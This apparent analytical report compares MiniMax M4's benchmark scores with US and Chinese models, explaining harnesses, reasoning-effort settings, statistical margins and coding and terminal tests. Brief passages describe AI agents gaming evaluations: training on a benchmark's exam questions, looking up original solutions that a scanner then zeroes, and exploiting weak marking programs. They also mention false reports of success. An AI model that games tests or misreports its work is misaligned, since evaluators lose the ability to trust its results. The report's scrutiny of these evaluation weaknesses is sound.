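# MiniMax M4 benchmark results compared with leading US and Chinese models

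## What MiniMax M4 is and how such models are tested

MiniMax M4 is a large language model from MiniMax, an AI company in Shanghai. The company released it on the evening of 3 December 2026, along with a table of its benchmark results, as Liu reported in *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (2026). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Outside testers released their own figures within three days. This report calls a score "published" if MiniMax printed it in its launch material, whoever ran the test, and "independent" if it comes from a body that neither made nor sells the model, because the two deserve different amounts of trust.

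Former employees of SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company, founded MiniMax in 2021. The company, which also makes video generators, went public in January 2026, according to the news site The Decoder. M4 succeeds M3, a June 2026 model. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists M3 at about 428 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, more than six times as many, but it uses only 66 billion of them, about 2.4%, on any one token. (A token is the unit of text that models process and providers charge for, roughly a short word or part of one.) This is possible because M4 is a mixture-of-experts model, as the software directory TrustList notes in *MiniMax M4*. The network consists largely of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks only a few of them to process each token. The cost of running M4 depends much more on the number of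 parameters used per token than on the total, and neither number is a good predictor of its test results.

Two other parts of the specification matter more for the scores. The first is the context window, the amount of material a model can take into account at once. M4's is a million tokens. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, puts that at about 1,500 A4 pages on its *MiniMax-M4* page. A window this large is useful because an agent that works for hours fills it with file contents and error messages. The second is the types of input M4 accepts. MiniMax describes the model as natively multimodal. It accepts images and video as well as text, though Artificial Analysis lists only text and images as inputs. Its output is text, so when M4 "makes" a game or a 3D scene, it writes code that a browser or another program displays.

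MiniMax also put unusual emphasis on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever worked. The company used the equivalent of 20% of M4's pre-training compute for this stage, and trained specialist models in 28 domains before merging them. Many benchmarks resemble the tasks used in reinforcement learning, so this stage probably affected M4's scores more than any other part of its training.

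MiniMax has promised to make M4 an open-weights model, meaning one whose parameters anyone may download, but had not done so as of 6 December. The company first wants to finish internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to do within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). Until then, people can use M4 only through MiniMax's own coding product and its API, which lets other software send requests to the model. It costs a small fraction of what the top US models cost. MiniMax has reduced some of the public version's cybersecurity abilities and reserves a separate Cyber edition for approved research institutions, according to TrustList.

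Artificial Analysis currently classifies M4 as proprietary because MiniMax has not released its weights. It compares proprietary models with others in the same price band, and open-weights models with other open models of similar size. M4's rank in its class could therefore change when MiniMax releases the weights, even if its scores stay the same.

### The models M4 is up against

MiniMax claims that on most of the tasks it observed, M4 "stands at the intelligence frontier of both Chinese and open-source models". This claim does not cover closed US models. The main questions are therefore whether M4 is among the best Chinese models, how far it trails the US ones, and whether that gap varies by type of work.

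| Company | Country | Main models for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Neon |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4 Max |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.4 |

Google names its Gemini 4 models after chemical elements. It announced the first, Argon, on 30 September 2026 and opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October, with Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon followed in November. Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) places Neon between Hydrogen and Carbon in the range and reports that it replaces Argon in the Gemini app. The range is not ordered by ability, since Neon at its highest setting scored one point higher than the more expensive Carbon on Artificial Analysis's combined index.

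OpenAI's model names indicate tiers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. Both were released on 17 November 2026. Terra, a faster and cheaper model for high-volume work on a computer, has an older version number, as the title of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* shows. According to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, OpenAI scrapped a planned GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed the company's own safety and alignment standards, so the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra is GPT-6 Astra.

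The US model used for comparison with M4 is Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026. Anthropic also sells a more expensive line called Fable, but Opus 5.5 is close to the top of its range. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts it level with Claude Fable 5.1 on most work, and Constantin reports that Artificial Analysis gave Opus 5.5 and the newer Fable 5.2 the same score, 58, as coding agents.

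Claude Opus 4.6 is a much older model with a similar name, so the two are easy to confuse. It dates from early 2026, and GMT8 Press' *The global state-of-the-art programming model MiniMax M2.5 is now online* (2026) shows that MiniMax's M2.5 was compared with it that February. A model that matches Opus 4.6 in December has therefore reached the level of models from about ten months earlier.

### Three kinds of test

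The simplest kind of benchmark is an exam. The tester sends the model a question, and a program compares the model's answer with a reference answer. If a right answer can be worded in many ways, a second model makes the comparison. The score is usually the percentage of right answers, though some exams also deduct marks for wrong ones, so a model scores higher by saying it doesn't know than by answering wrongly. AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond and CritPt, three of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's index, work broadly like this. Exams are cheap to run, and their marking leaves little room for dispute. But if a question or a close copy of it is in the training data, the model may be remembering the answer rather than working it out. A good exam score also doesn't show that a model can keep a piece of work on track for three hours.

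Agent tasks test a model's ability to work as an agent, which means working in steps, calling tools and reading their results until a task is done. In a typical coding test, the tester puts the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer, with a real software project and a description of a bug. The model searches the files, edits some of them, runs the program, reads the error and tries again. When it stops, the tester's script runs the altered project and checks only whether it now behaves as it should, not which steps the model took.

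A change can pass every automatic test and still be code that no maintainer would accept, and a badly written test can fail a correct solution. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, therefore sets a stricter standard. Rojas describes its tasks as merge-ready changes to real codebases, which means changes fit to go into the project as they stand. Agent tests have also spread well beyond programming. Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI uses, includes turning architectural drawings into a 3D model and logging an animated film shot by shot. Where nobody can write a script to identify good work, as with a business memo, testers usually have a grader, often another model, mark the result against a list of requirements, so the score depends partly on judgement.

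For some outputs even a list of requirements misses the point. Whether a web page looks good is a matter of taste, so the tester asks people. Two models receive the same request, a voter sees the two results side by side, usually without the models' names, and picks the better one. From many thousands of such votes a leaderboard computes a preference rating for each model. On the scale most leaderboards use, the ratings translate back into votes by a simple formula:

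P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is A's rating minus B's. A should win about 53% of the votes with a lead of 20 points, 64% with 100 points and 76% with 200 points. A rating only has meaning relative to the others in the same pool. Voters reward what they can see in a minute or so, which favours a good-looking page over one whose buttons all work.

### What moves a score when the model stays the same

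A benchmark score depends on both the model and the set-up used to test it. Changing the set-up can shift the score by more than the gap between two rival models.

The harness, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and limits during a test, can affect the model's score. Harnesses may differ in how many steps they allow, such as fifty or five hundred, and in whether they show the model all of a long error message or only the first lines. MiniMax published a score of 76.3% for its earlier model M2.5 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and added in brackets that this was "with context management". This means the harness removes or condenses old search results as the context window fills, so the agent can keep searching when it would otherwise have run out of room. That is a reasonable way to use a model, but readers who miss the note in brackets may not realise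 that the score isn't directly comparable with those of rivals tested without the same help.

Reasoning effort is a setting, from low to max on M4, for how much the model thinks before it answers. More thinking means more tokens, more time and more money, and often a better result. The programmer Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, had the new OpenAI models draw a pelican riding a bicycle at several settings. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at high effort, 17.70 cents at xhigh and 88.71 cents at max. The max version had layered feathers and a trailing scarf, and the high version had simpler plumage. It was the same model with the same request, at nearly eight times the cost. (One drawing per setting is thin evidence about quality, since a second try might have come out differently. The difference in cost is harder to put down to luck.)

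Companies report results at different effort settings, and sometimes one company uses two. In its announcement of GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI gives the model's improvement on Agents' Last Exam at medium effort, then compares its token use with that of Claude Opus 5.5 at max. Gemini 4 Neon has four levels, with high as the default, but Constantin reports that the index score Google advertised came from xhigh. M4's default is max, according to Artificial Analysis. A tester who leaves every model on its default would therefore run M4 at its highest setting and Neon one level below its highest. Comparing each model at its highest setting is a fairer test of ability, though it can favor models that few people would pay to run that way.

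A model's score also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Models generate text partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each task in a benchmark, and its attempts are independent. With one attempt per task, its expected score is 60%. With three attempts, the expected score is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, if one success is enough, and 0.6³, or about 22%, if all three must succeed. The gaps are smaller on real benchmarks, because a model solves some tasks every time and others never, but the scores fall in the same order. The best practice is to run the whole benchmark several times with one attempt per task and report the average.

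Averaging several runs reduces the effect of luck between runs, but not the effect of which tasks happen to be in the set. For a benchmark of n separate tasks on which a model's true success rate is p, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 3.5 points either way. With 100 tasks, the margin is nearly 8 points. The uncertainty about the gap between two models is often smaller than these figures suggest, because both attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same hard ones. Still, a one-point lead on a benchmark of 100 tasks is a difference of one task, and a different harness or a slightly higher reasoning effort setting could easily reverse it.

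## The scores MiniMax published at launch

MiniMax released M4's results as images. Its launch page has an overview chart and a fuller table with notes, and it also posted the scores in M4's GitHub repository. News reports mostly summarize the table as a count of wins. *M4给MiniMax续命*, an article from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), says M4 came first among open models on 27 of 30 mainstream evaluations, but it doesn't list the 30 or name the three that M4 didn't win. The count also doesn't show how large each win was.

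SandBase's *MiniMax M4 最全实测* (2026) repeats six of the individual scores. SandBase sells access to M4, so it has a reason to flatter the model, but it copied these scores from the official numbers, and M4 does badly in one of the comparisons SandBase chose.

| Benchmark | M4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Neon | Who produced M4's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design Arena (HTML), preference rating | 1440 | 1445 | 1437 | Voters on an outside leaderboard |
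| Code Arena (WebDev), preference rating | 1725 | – | – | Voters on an outside leaderboard |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0, long coding tasks | 33.0 | 46.9 | – | Probably Artificial Analysis |

A dash means SandBase gives no score for that model. SandBase also reports that M4's Code Arena rating was the highest of any open model.

The three models are practically level on Design Arena. M4 trails Opus 5.5 by five points, so it should win about 49% of the votes against it. On FrontierCode-AA, Opus 5.5 scores 13.9 points more than M4, or about 42% higher. Luck in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain that gap, which would be about twice its standard error even if the benchmark had only 100 tasks.

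### Who measured the scores

The two preference ratings come from outside voters rather than MiniMax's own testing. MiniMax published them at launch, so people must have voted on M4 before its release. A new model's rating is usually based on fewer votes than an established model's, so a lead or deficit of a few points may not last.

The origin of the FrontierCode-AA score is less clear. AA presumably stands for Artificial Analysis, which uses this version of Cognition's benchmark in its tests. *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Artificial Analysis released a score of 33% for M4 on 5 December, two days after MiniMax published 33.0. Either Artificial Analysis tested M4 before the launch and gave MiniMax the result, or MiniMax ran the benchmark itself and got the same number.

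Because the two figures match, Artificial Analysis probably measured the score, though neither SandBase nor IT之家 says so. If the difference between two separate runs had a standard deviation of two points, the runs would agree to within half a point only about one time in five, whereas a copied figure would always agree. If Artificial Analysis did measure the score, the two figures are a single measurement, and their agreement is no evidence that a second run would give the same result.

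*MiniMax不是慕容复*, an opinion piece in 钛媒体, lists three more benchmarks on which M4 was among the top open models: Agent Arena, PostTrainBench and Finance Agent. It gives no scores for them and doesn't say who ran them. Agent Arena is an outside leaderboard like Code Arena, but the results on the other two could come from either MiniMax or the benchmark owners.

SandBase copies the official numbers but leaves out the harness and reasoning effort used to produce them. If a company runs its own model in a harness tuned for it and takes its rivals' scores from public leaderboards, the comparison will tend to favour its own model. The FrontierCode-AA comparison avoids this problem if Artificial Analysis tested both M4 and Opus 5.5. For any row that MiniMax ran itself, the harness and effort setting are the first things to check.

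MiniMax does name its source for one rival's figure, in a comparison of throughput, the total amount of text a system produces for all its users in a given time. MiniMax reports that M4 on Huawei's 950DT chip has three times the throughput of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, with both systems delivering 100 tokens per second to each user. It credits the Kimi data to SemiAnalysis. The result looks remarkable because, by MiniMax's account, the 950DT has only 13% of the GB300's computing power and half its fast memory.

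But the comparison changes both the model and the chip. 钛媒体 warns that it doesn't show Chinese chips overtaking foreign ones under equal conditions. A cleaner experiment would run both models on both chips. MiniMax credits M4's architecture for the advantage, which is plausible because M4 keeps most of its working memory on cheap solid-state drives. Throughput affects the cost of running M4 but not the quality of its answers.

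### What the frontier claim covers

MiniMax claims that M4 is at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models on most of the tasks the company observed. The fields it lists are coding, domain knowledge, RSI, chip design, finance and business, design (including 3D modelling, games and video production), and computer use.

Each part of that wording limits the claim. "Most" allows for some losses, and a model can be "at the frontier" without being first if it is close to the leader. The claim covers both Chinese models and open models, which are separate groups because a Chinese model may be closed and an open model may come from another country. It applies only to the tasks MiniMax looked at. The Chinese version, as Liu reports it, is slightly broader and refers to most tasks that "can be observed".

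The choice of benchmarks can greatly change the result. If a company tested its model on 60 benchmarks, led the open models on 30, and published 27 of those wins and three of the losses, readers would see a 90% win rate instead of the true 50%. There is no sign that MiniMax did this, but a count of 27 out of 30 can't rule it out.

The benchmarks that Chinese reports single out also lean toward practical work. 钛媒体 lists FrontierCode, Code Arena, Agent Arena, PostTrainBench, Finance Agent and Design Arena, none of which is an exam, and describes them as tests of practical engineering work. M4's specialist training covered many kinds of practical work, so one would expect it to look best on these tests. They also resemble the work people pay agents to do, which is a fair reason to feature them.

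Early outside results support MiniMax's claim as worded, but not the stronger claim in many headlines that M4 is the best Chinese model. M4 scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's combined index, level with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Huxiu's *MiniMax M4发布* (2026) notes that the eleven models above them were all closed. In results reported by IT之家, Kimi scored 68% to M4's 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests work in a command-line terminal.

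The technology magazine 爱范儿, which had early access to M4, came to a similar view in *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026). Its testers rated M4's overall intelligence above that of the previous best Chinese models and somewhat below that of Gemini 4 Argon and Neon. They thought M4 could match current GPT models and the previous generation of Claude Opus on certain tasks when it had well-tuned tools. The magazine chose the tasks itself, so these impressions carry less weight than a benchmark with many tasks, but the testers had used the models directly and were willing to rank M4 below a rival.

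MiniMax has been fairly open about trailing the US models. SandBase quotes the company as saying there is "still a considerable gap" to the best overseas models (还有不小的差距). The FrontierCode-AA scores and the combined index both show this gap. Opus 5.5 has 59 points on the index to M4's 47, according to 快科技's *开源AI第一 新版MiniMax M4.1已在路上* (2026). Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, would not promise that the next version, M4.1, will beat Opus 5.5, and said only that the gap will keep shrinking.

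At a company event on 6 December, the founder, Yan Junjie, called M4 "possibly the best model in China at present" but said that MiniMax had internally given it just 50 marks, as ITBear科技资讯's *M4多项评测开源第一，MiniMax创始人却自评50分* (2026) reports. Yan used the mark, which isn't a benchmark result, to argue that M4 has unused potential, because reinforcement learning took a fairly small share of the computing power. MiniMax plans to raise that share to 50% in the next stage.

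Yan also accepts that Chinese models have been improving more slowly than overseas ones. In 东方财富网's *逼近3万亿、榨干两颗国芯* (2026), he attributes this to base models that are too small and reinforcement learning that isn't good enough. M4 was an attempt to fix both. Its remaining gap to Opus 5.5 suggests that it only partly succeeded, or that the US companies improved in the meantime.

### RSI, chip design and finance

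RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research faster. Chinese commentators treat it as one reason US companies are pulling ahead. 钛媒体 lists it alongside limits on computing power and measures that stop rivals from training on a model's outputs. A Chinese model that is good at AI research would therefore matter beyond its own score, because it could help build better models.

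A benchmark can test only part of this process. MiniMax's claim probably refers to post-training, since 钛媒体 names PostTrainBench among M4's strong results and ITBear科技资讯 reports that M4 came first among open models in post-training. Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into one that follows instructions and solves problems. In PostTrainBench, an agent receives a small base model and limited computing time. It chooses the training data and method, runs the training, and submits the finished model. The score depends on how well that model does on other benchmarks.

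This is real AI research work, and an agent that does it well could save engineers a lot of time. But the goal is fixed in advance and the feedback is quick. Deciding which questions are worth studying and keeping a training run stable on thousands of chips are different skills. An agent could also cheat by training its model on the final exam questions, so testers have to check for that. And M4's first place among open models doesn't show how far it is behind the US models, which is the comparison that matters most for RSI.

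*用了M4两天，我们发现闫俊杰没给的那50分，扣在哪了* describes a related job that a tester writing for 钛媒体 gave M4. M4 had to build a physics simulation and use reinforcement learning to train a simulated two-jointed robot arm to reach a target. M4 found that essential software was missing from its computer, installed it and ran 2,172 rounds of training. According to M4's own report, the arm's success rate on 50 new test cases rose from zero to 58%.

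M4 then tested the arm under changed conditions, without retraining it. When the arm's segments were 30% heavier, success fell to 14%. Doubling the friction-like resistance in the joints as well lowered it to 12%. M4 marked this test as a failure in its report. A conventional controller, which needs no training, reached the target in all 50 of the original cases, though it broke the movement limits more often. M4 used the weaker method because the tester had insisted on reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that M4 can carry a small training project from an empty computer to a candid write-up, although the trained arm was mediocre.

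The evidence for the chip design claim is thinner. 钛媒体's list of benchmarks includes none for chip design, and 东方财富网 says only that M4 is good at it. In chip design tests, a model usually writes a circuit in a hardware description language, code that specifies how a chip's components connect and behave. A simulator then checks whether the circuit produces the correct outputs. Harder tests also measure the circuit's size, speed and power use, because a circuit that works in simulation can still be too big or slow to be worth making. The claim deserves little weight without a named benchmark and a rival's score.

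钛媒体's list does name a finance benchmark, which is probably Finance Agent, run by Vals AI, a US company that tests models. Its questions are like those a junior financial analyst might get, and the model is given tools for searching company filings. It has to find the right documents, pull out the right numbers and calculate correctly from them, so one early mistake can ruin the answer. This is a useful test of research on listed companies, but MiniMax's claim is about "finance and business", which also includes work such as budgeting and negotiation that this kind of test barely covers.

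### The browser M4 wrote in 24 hours

In a demonstration described by SandBase, MiniMax gave M4 an empty folder and 24 hours to write a desktop web browser. MiniMax did not allow it to use Chromium, WebKit or any other existing browser engine, the part that turns a page's code into what the user sees. M4 made more than 4,000 rounds of tool calls and checked images of its output for mistakes. It wrote 120,000 lines of Rust code, and the browser scored 100 out of 100 on Acid3.

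Those figures work out at about 30 lines of finished code per round, with a round roughly every 20 seconds if M4 used the whole day. At ten tokens a line, the finished program would be about 1.2 million tokens, more than M4's context window can hold, so M4 must have worked on the browser in parts that still had to fit together. Many agents lose track of a project well before it gets that large, so this is good evidence that M4 can sometimes sustain very long work.

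The Acid3 score is less impressive than it sounds. Acid3 is a web page from 2008 that runs 100 small checks on how a browser handles scripts, styles and page structure. Passing them all takes a lot of correct code, but websites now rely on many features it doesn't check. A browser could score 100 and still fail to display an online shop or play a video. Acid3 and the source code of several browsers that pass it have also been public for years, so M4's training data may have included much of the relevant material. If M4 could run Acid3 while it worked, it could have kept fixing failures until none were left.

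A single success is also weak evidence of how often M4 would succeed. If its true chance of finishing such a browser were 10%, MiniMax would have an 88% chance of getting at least one success to show from 20 attempts. Even if this was the only attempt, a standard 95% confidence bound would allow a success rate as low as 5%. The demonstration does show that the success rate isn't zero, which would have been in doubt for earlier open models on a task this large.

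Outside testers are more likely to report the attempts that go wrong. When 钛媒体's tester asked M4 for an explorable 3D research base on the sea floor, a much smaller job than a browser, the first version opened as a black screen. M4 took about another half hour to get it working.

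## Coding in repositories and terminals

Artificial Analysis tested M4 on three coding benchmarks, with mixed results. M4 scored 8 points higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro at changing large software projects but 12 points lower at command-line work. The difference may be partly due to what each test requires and how it is marked.

### FrontierCode-AA 2.0

A repository is the folder that holds a software project's code and the history of its changes. In an open-source project, anyone can propose a change, and maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. Cognition worked with open-source maintainers to build its test of whether code changes are ready to merge. Artificial Analysis's version of the test, FrontierCode-AA 2.0, has 132 tasks, all private.

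The model starts with a copy of a real repository and a description of one problem, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains for the previous version. It has to find and fix the problem and also learn the project's conventions. Artificial Analysis runs the model in Stirrup, its own harness, and allows up to 500 turns, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If the model reaches the time limit, the grader marks the repository as the model left it.

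The grader runs tests that the model hasn't seen and applies a list of requirements. In version 1.1, maintainers wrote these requirements, which cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's style and conventions. An attempt that fails any blocking requirement scores zero, and one that passes them all scores between 70% and 100%, depending on how many of the other requirements it meets. Each model attempts every task three times, and the final score is the average.

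Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* cites experiments by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. In those experiments, models with high scores on older coding benchmarks often wrote changes that maintainers would have rejected.

M4's score of 33 means that between 33% and 47% of its changes were fit to merge, because each successful attempt earned between 70% and 100% of the marks. The same calculation gives 47% to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 25% to 36% for Kimi.

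Because the tasks come from real projects, the original fix is sometimes online, and the model has internet access. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index 方法论*, a scanner checks the record of each attempt and gives a zero if the model looked up the original solution. Claude Opus 5.5 reviews the evidence in less clear cases. This is a possible conflict of interest, since Opus 5.5 is also one of the models being compared, but the review affects only attempts that the scanner has flagged.

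### Terminal-Bench 4.1

A terminal is a text window where a user types commands and the computer prints the results. Programmers use it to install software, move data, run programs and repair servers. Terminal-Bench, developed by Stanford University researchers, the Laude Institute and volunteers, tests whether a model can do this kind of work without help.

Its 66 tasks cover much more than programming. Judging by their names, they include moving a working database (live-database-cutover), handling insurance claims (medical-claims-processing), designing a machine part (freecad-impeller) and writing down the notes of a choir recording (satb-audio-transcription).

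The model gets written instructions and a computer that it controls through typed commands. Artificial Analysis uses a deliberately simple harness called mini-swe-agent, with a limit of 500 steps. This harness never shortens or summarises earlier output, so the model has the full record of its work at each step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens on average, 500 steps would fill M4's million-token context window.

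When the model finishes, a separate program tests the result on another sealed-off computer. The attempt passes only if every test passes, so partial work earns no credit. The published score is the percentage of attempts that pass, with three attempts per task.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 gave models more time, with a limit of eight hours for every task. It also removed eight tasks and fixed 19. Two of the removed tasks had become so easy that they no longer distinguished the latest models, and two others had public solutions.

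Version 4.1 has the same tasks and instructions but better marking programs. Some of the old programs rejected valid solutions, and others were easier to trick. Because the tasks and instructions didn't change, testers could mark saved work again without rerunning the model. Scores from the two versions are therefore roughly comparable, though a model that had benefited from weak marking could lose points.

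### Terminal-Bench-Science

Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 applies the same format to research. It has 70 tasks: 19 in the life sciences, 17 in the physical sciences, 17 in mathematics, nine in engineering and eight in the earth sciences. Scientists based the tasks on real research, and experts reviewed each one.

Artificial Analysis again uses mini-swe-agent and three attempts per task, but it allows 1,000 steps. The harness stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds, so the model has to run longer simulations in the background and check the results later. The benchmark therefore measures some practical skill with computers as well as scientific knowledge. As in Terminal-Bench, an attempt passes only if every test passes.

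### The scores

Most of the scores below come from Artificial Analysis's tests, as IT之家 reported them. The Opus 5.5 score comes from MiniMax's launch table, as copied by SandBase, and the Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores come from Artificial Analysis's *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*.

| Model | FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
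| MiniMax M4 | 33 | 56 | – | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.9 | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.4 | 28 | – | – | – |
| Qwen4 Max | 26 | – | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25 | 68 | 67.2 | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | – | – | 65.2 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | – | – | 64.1 | – |

A dash means that none of these sources gives a score.

On FrontierCode-AA, M4 scores highest of the four Chinese models but well below Opus 5.5. Its score is closer to Kimi's, the lowest of the four, than to Opus's.

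The Opus comparison may not be fair. Artificial Analysis uses FrontierCode-AA both in its combined index, where it runs every model in Stirrup, and in a separate ranking of coding agents, where each entry is a particular combination of model, settings and software. M4's 33 matches the index figure, but if the 46.9 for Opus came from the coding-agent ranking, better software around the model could explain part of the gap.

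Kimi is ahead of M4 on Terminal-Bench and had the highest score on version 4.0, slightly above Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra. M4 scored 56 on version 4.1, 8 points below Astra's score on version 4.0. Kimi's score barely changed between versions, which suggests that the new scoring doesn't greatly distort this comparison.

M4 scored 43 on Terminal-Bench-Science, which is hard to interpret without a rival's score. This is 13 points lower than its Terminal-Bench score, but that may only be because the science tasks are harder. M4 can still complete a substantial share of these expert-written research tasks, while its predecessor could complete almost none.

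### Which gaps are larger than chance

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks, but the right n is less obvious when each task is attempted three times. On Terminal-Bench, three attempts at each of 66 tasks make 198 attempts. If a model either always solves a task or always fails it, the second and third attempts add no information, and n is 66. If every task is equally hard for the model, the attempts are like 198 separate tasks, and n is 198. The right value is somewhere between 66 and 198.

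M4's 56% on Terminal-Bench has a standard error of 6.1 points with n = 66 and 3.5 points with n = 198. Its 43% on Terminal-Bench-Science has a standard error of 5.9 or 3.4 points, depending on the n used. For FrontierCode-AA, where attempts can earn partial marks, the same formula gives an upper limit of 4.1 points.

The standard error of the gap between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap larger than this margin about one time in 20.

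| Comparison | Test | Gap | 95% margin, counting tasks | 95% margin, counting attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 over M4 | FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 13.9 | 11.7 | 6.8 |
| M4 over Kimi | FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 8 | 10.9 | 6.3 |
| M4 over Qwen4 Max | FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 7 | 11.0 | 6.3 |
| M4 over GLM-5.4 | FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 5 | 11.1 | 6.4 |
| Kimi over M4 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 12 | 16.4 | 9.5 |

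Only Opus 5.5's lead over M4 exceeds both margins. M4's lead over GLM-5.4 exceeds neither, so M4 may not be better than GLM on this kind of work. M4's lead over Qwen4 Max and both gaps between M4 and Kimi exceed the smaller margin but not the larger.

These margins are usually too wide, because both models attempted the same tasks and only the tasks that one solved and the other failed affect the comparison. A 12-point gap on Terminal-Bench is about eight tasks. If Kimi solved ten tasks that M4 failed, and M4 solved two that Kimi failed, the gap would be 2.3 times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence. If the numbers were 18 and ten, the gap would still be eight tasks but only 1.5 times its standard error. Results for each task would show which case is closer to the truth.

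The reversal between the two benchmarks is more certain than either gap alone. Relative to Kimi, M4 does 20 points better on FrontierCode-AA than on Terminal-Bench. The 95% margin of error for that difference is 19.7 points, even when counting tasks rather than attempts. The two models therefore probably have different strengths, though Kimi could match M4 on another set of repository tasks.

### Why M4 and Kimi change places

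Reasoning effort probably doesn't explain the difference in scores. M4 runs at max by default, and IT之家 reports that Artificial Analysis also ran Kimi at its highest setting. Time limits are also unlikely to matter much on Terminal-Bench. M4 is slow, but it averaged 16.9 minutes per task across Artificial Analysis's combined index, far below the eight-hour limit.

Nor does Kimi seem to have won by exploiting weak marking. If it had, its score should have dropped when Terminal-Bench introduced stricter marking programs. Instead it went from 67.2% to 68%. (The new programs also accept some valid solutions that the old ones rejected, so a small loss from one change could be hidden by a gain from the other.)

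FrontierCode's unusual scoring could explain the gap between M4 and Kimi on its own only if nearly all of M4's acceptable changes earned close to full marks and nearly all of Kimi's earned close to the minimum. It is much more likely that a larger share of M4's changes were acceptable.

The most natural explanation is that the two benchmarks test different things. Terminal-Bench checks whether the final result is right, while FrontierCode also checks whether the project's maintainers would accept how the model did the work. A model that gets things working by messy methods would therefore do well on Terminal-Bench and badly on FrontierCode. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* similarly notes that an agent can be good at understanding a repository but worse at reliably changing it, or the reverse.

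If this explanation is right, most of Kimi's failed attempts on FrontierCode produced working code but broke a blocking rule on style or conventions.

Opus 5.5 isn't among the three models that Artificial Analysis lists as scoring highest on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If the ranking included Opus 5.5, it scored lower than Kimi on that benchmark, despite scoring nearly twice as high as Kimi on FrontierCode. That would suggest that Kimi is unusually good at terminal work for its general coding ability, and that M4 isn't especially bad at it.

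The harness is harder to rule out. Both models used Stirrup on FrontierCode and mini-swe-agent on Terminal-Bench, so neither had better tools on either test. But Kimi may work better in mini-swe-agent because its developer trained it with a similar harness. The harness and the type of work both change between the two tests, so these scores can't separate their effects. Running Terminal-Bench in Stirrup would help to separate them.

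Terminal-Bench's tasks and solutions are also public, while FrontierCode's tasks are private. A model that had seen the public tasks in training would show the same pattern of results as Kimi. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and Moonshot could have produced the pattern legitimately by training Kimi on many similar terminal tasks. FrontierCode is still the safer guide to how the models would do on unfamiliar work.

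MiniMax's limits on M4's cybersecurity abilities may also have lowered its Terminal-Bench score. The benchmark includes security tasks, and a refusal counts as a failure. Judging by the task names, about five of the 66 tasks involve security or code-breaking. If M4 failed all five because of these limits, its score would have been 7.6 points higher without them. Even under that generous assumption, Kimi would lead by 4 points.

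Task length is a possible explanation, but there is little evidence for or against it. M4's 24-hour browser project suggests that it can sustain long work, while its lower score on the science test, which allows twice as many steps, could suggest the opposite. Neither is strong evidence about Kimi. 快科技 guesses instead that M4 is strong at front-end code, the part of a program that users see, and weaker at back-end code, which runs behind it. That would fit a poor result in the terminal, but the site gives no data to support it.

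### Other early results

Huxiu reports that M4 ranks first among open models on both Agent Arena and Code Arena, but gives no scores. The Agent Arena result is more relevant to long tasks, since the Code Arena result comes from web development.

Developers' own trials have been mostly favourable. SandBase quotes one who ran about 20 tests and a task in a large codebase and found M4 "quite reliable as a coding agent". The developer added that M4 doesn't lie or hide what it can't do. This honesty is useful because a false report of success can waste more time than an admitted failure, but neither FrontierCode nor Terminal-Bench gives credit for it.

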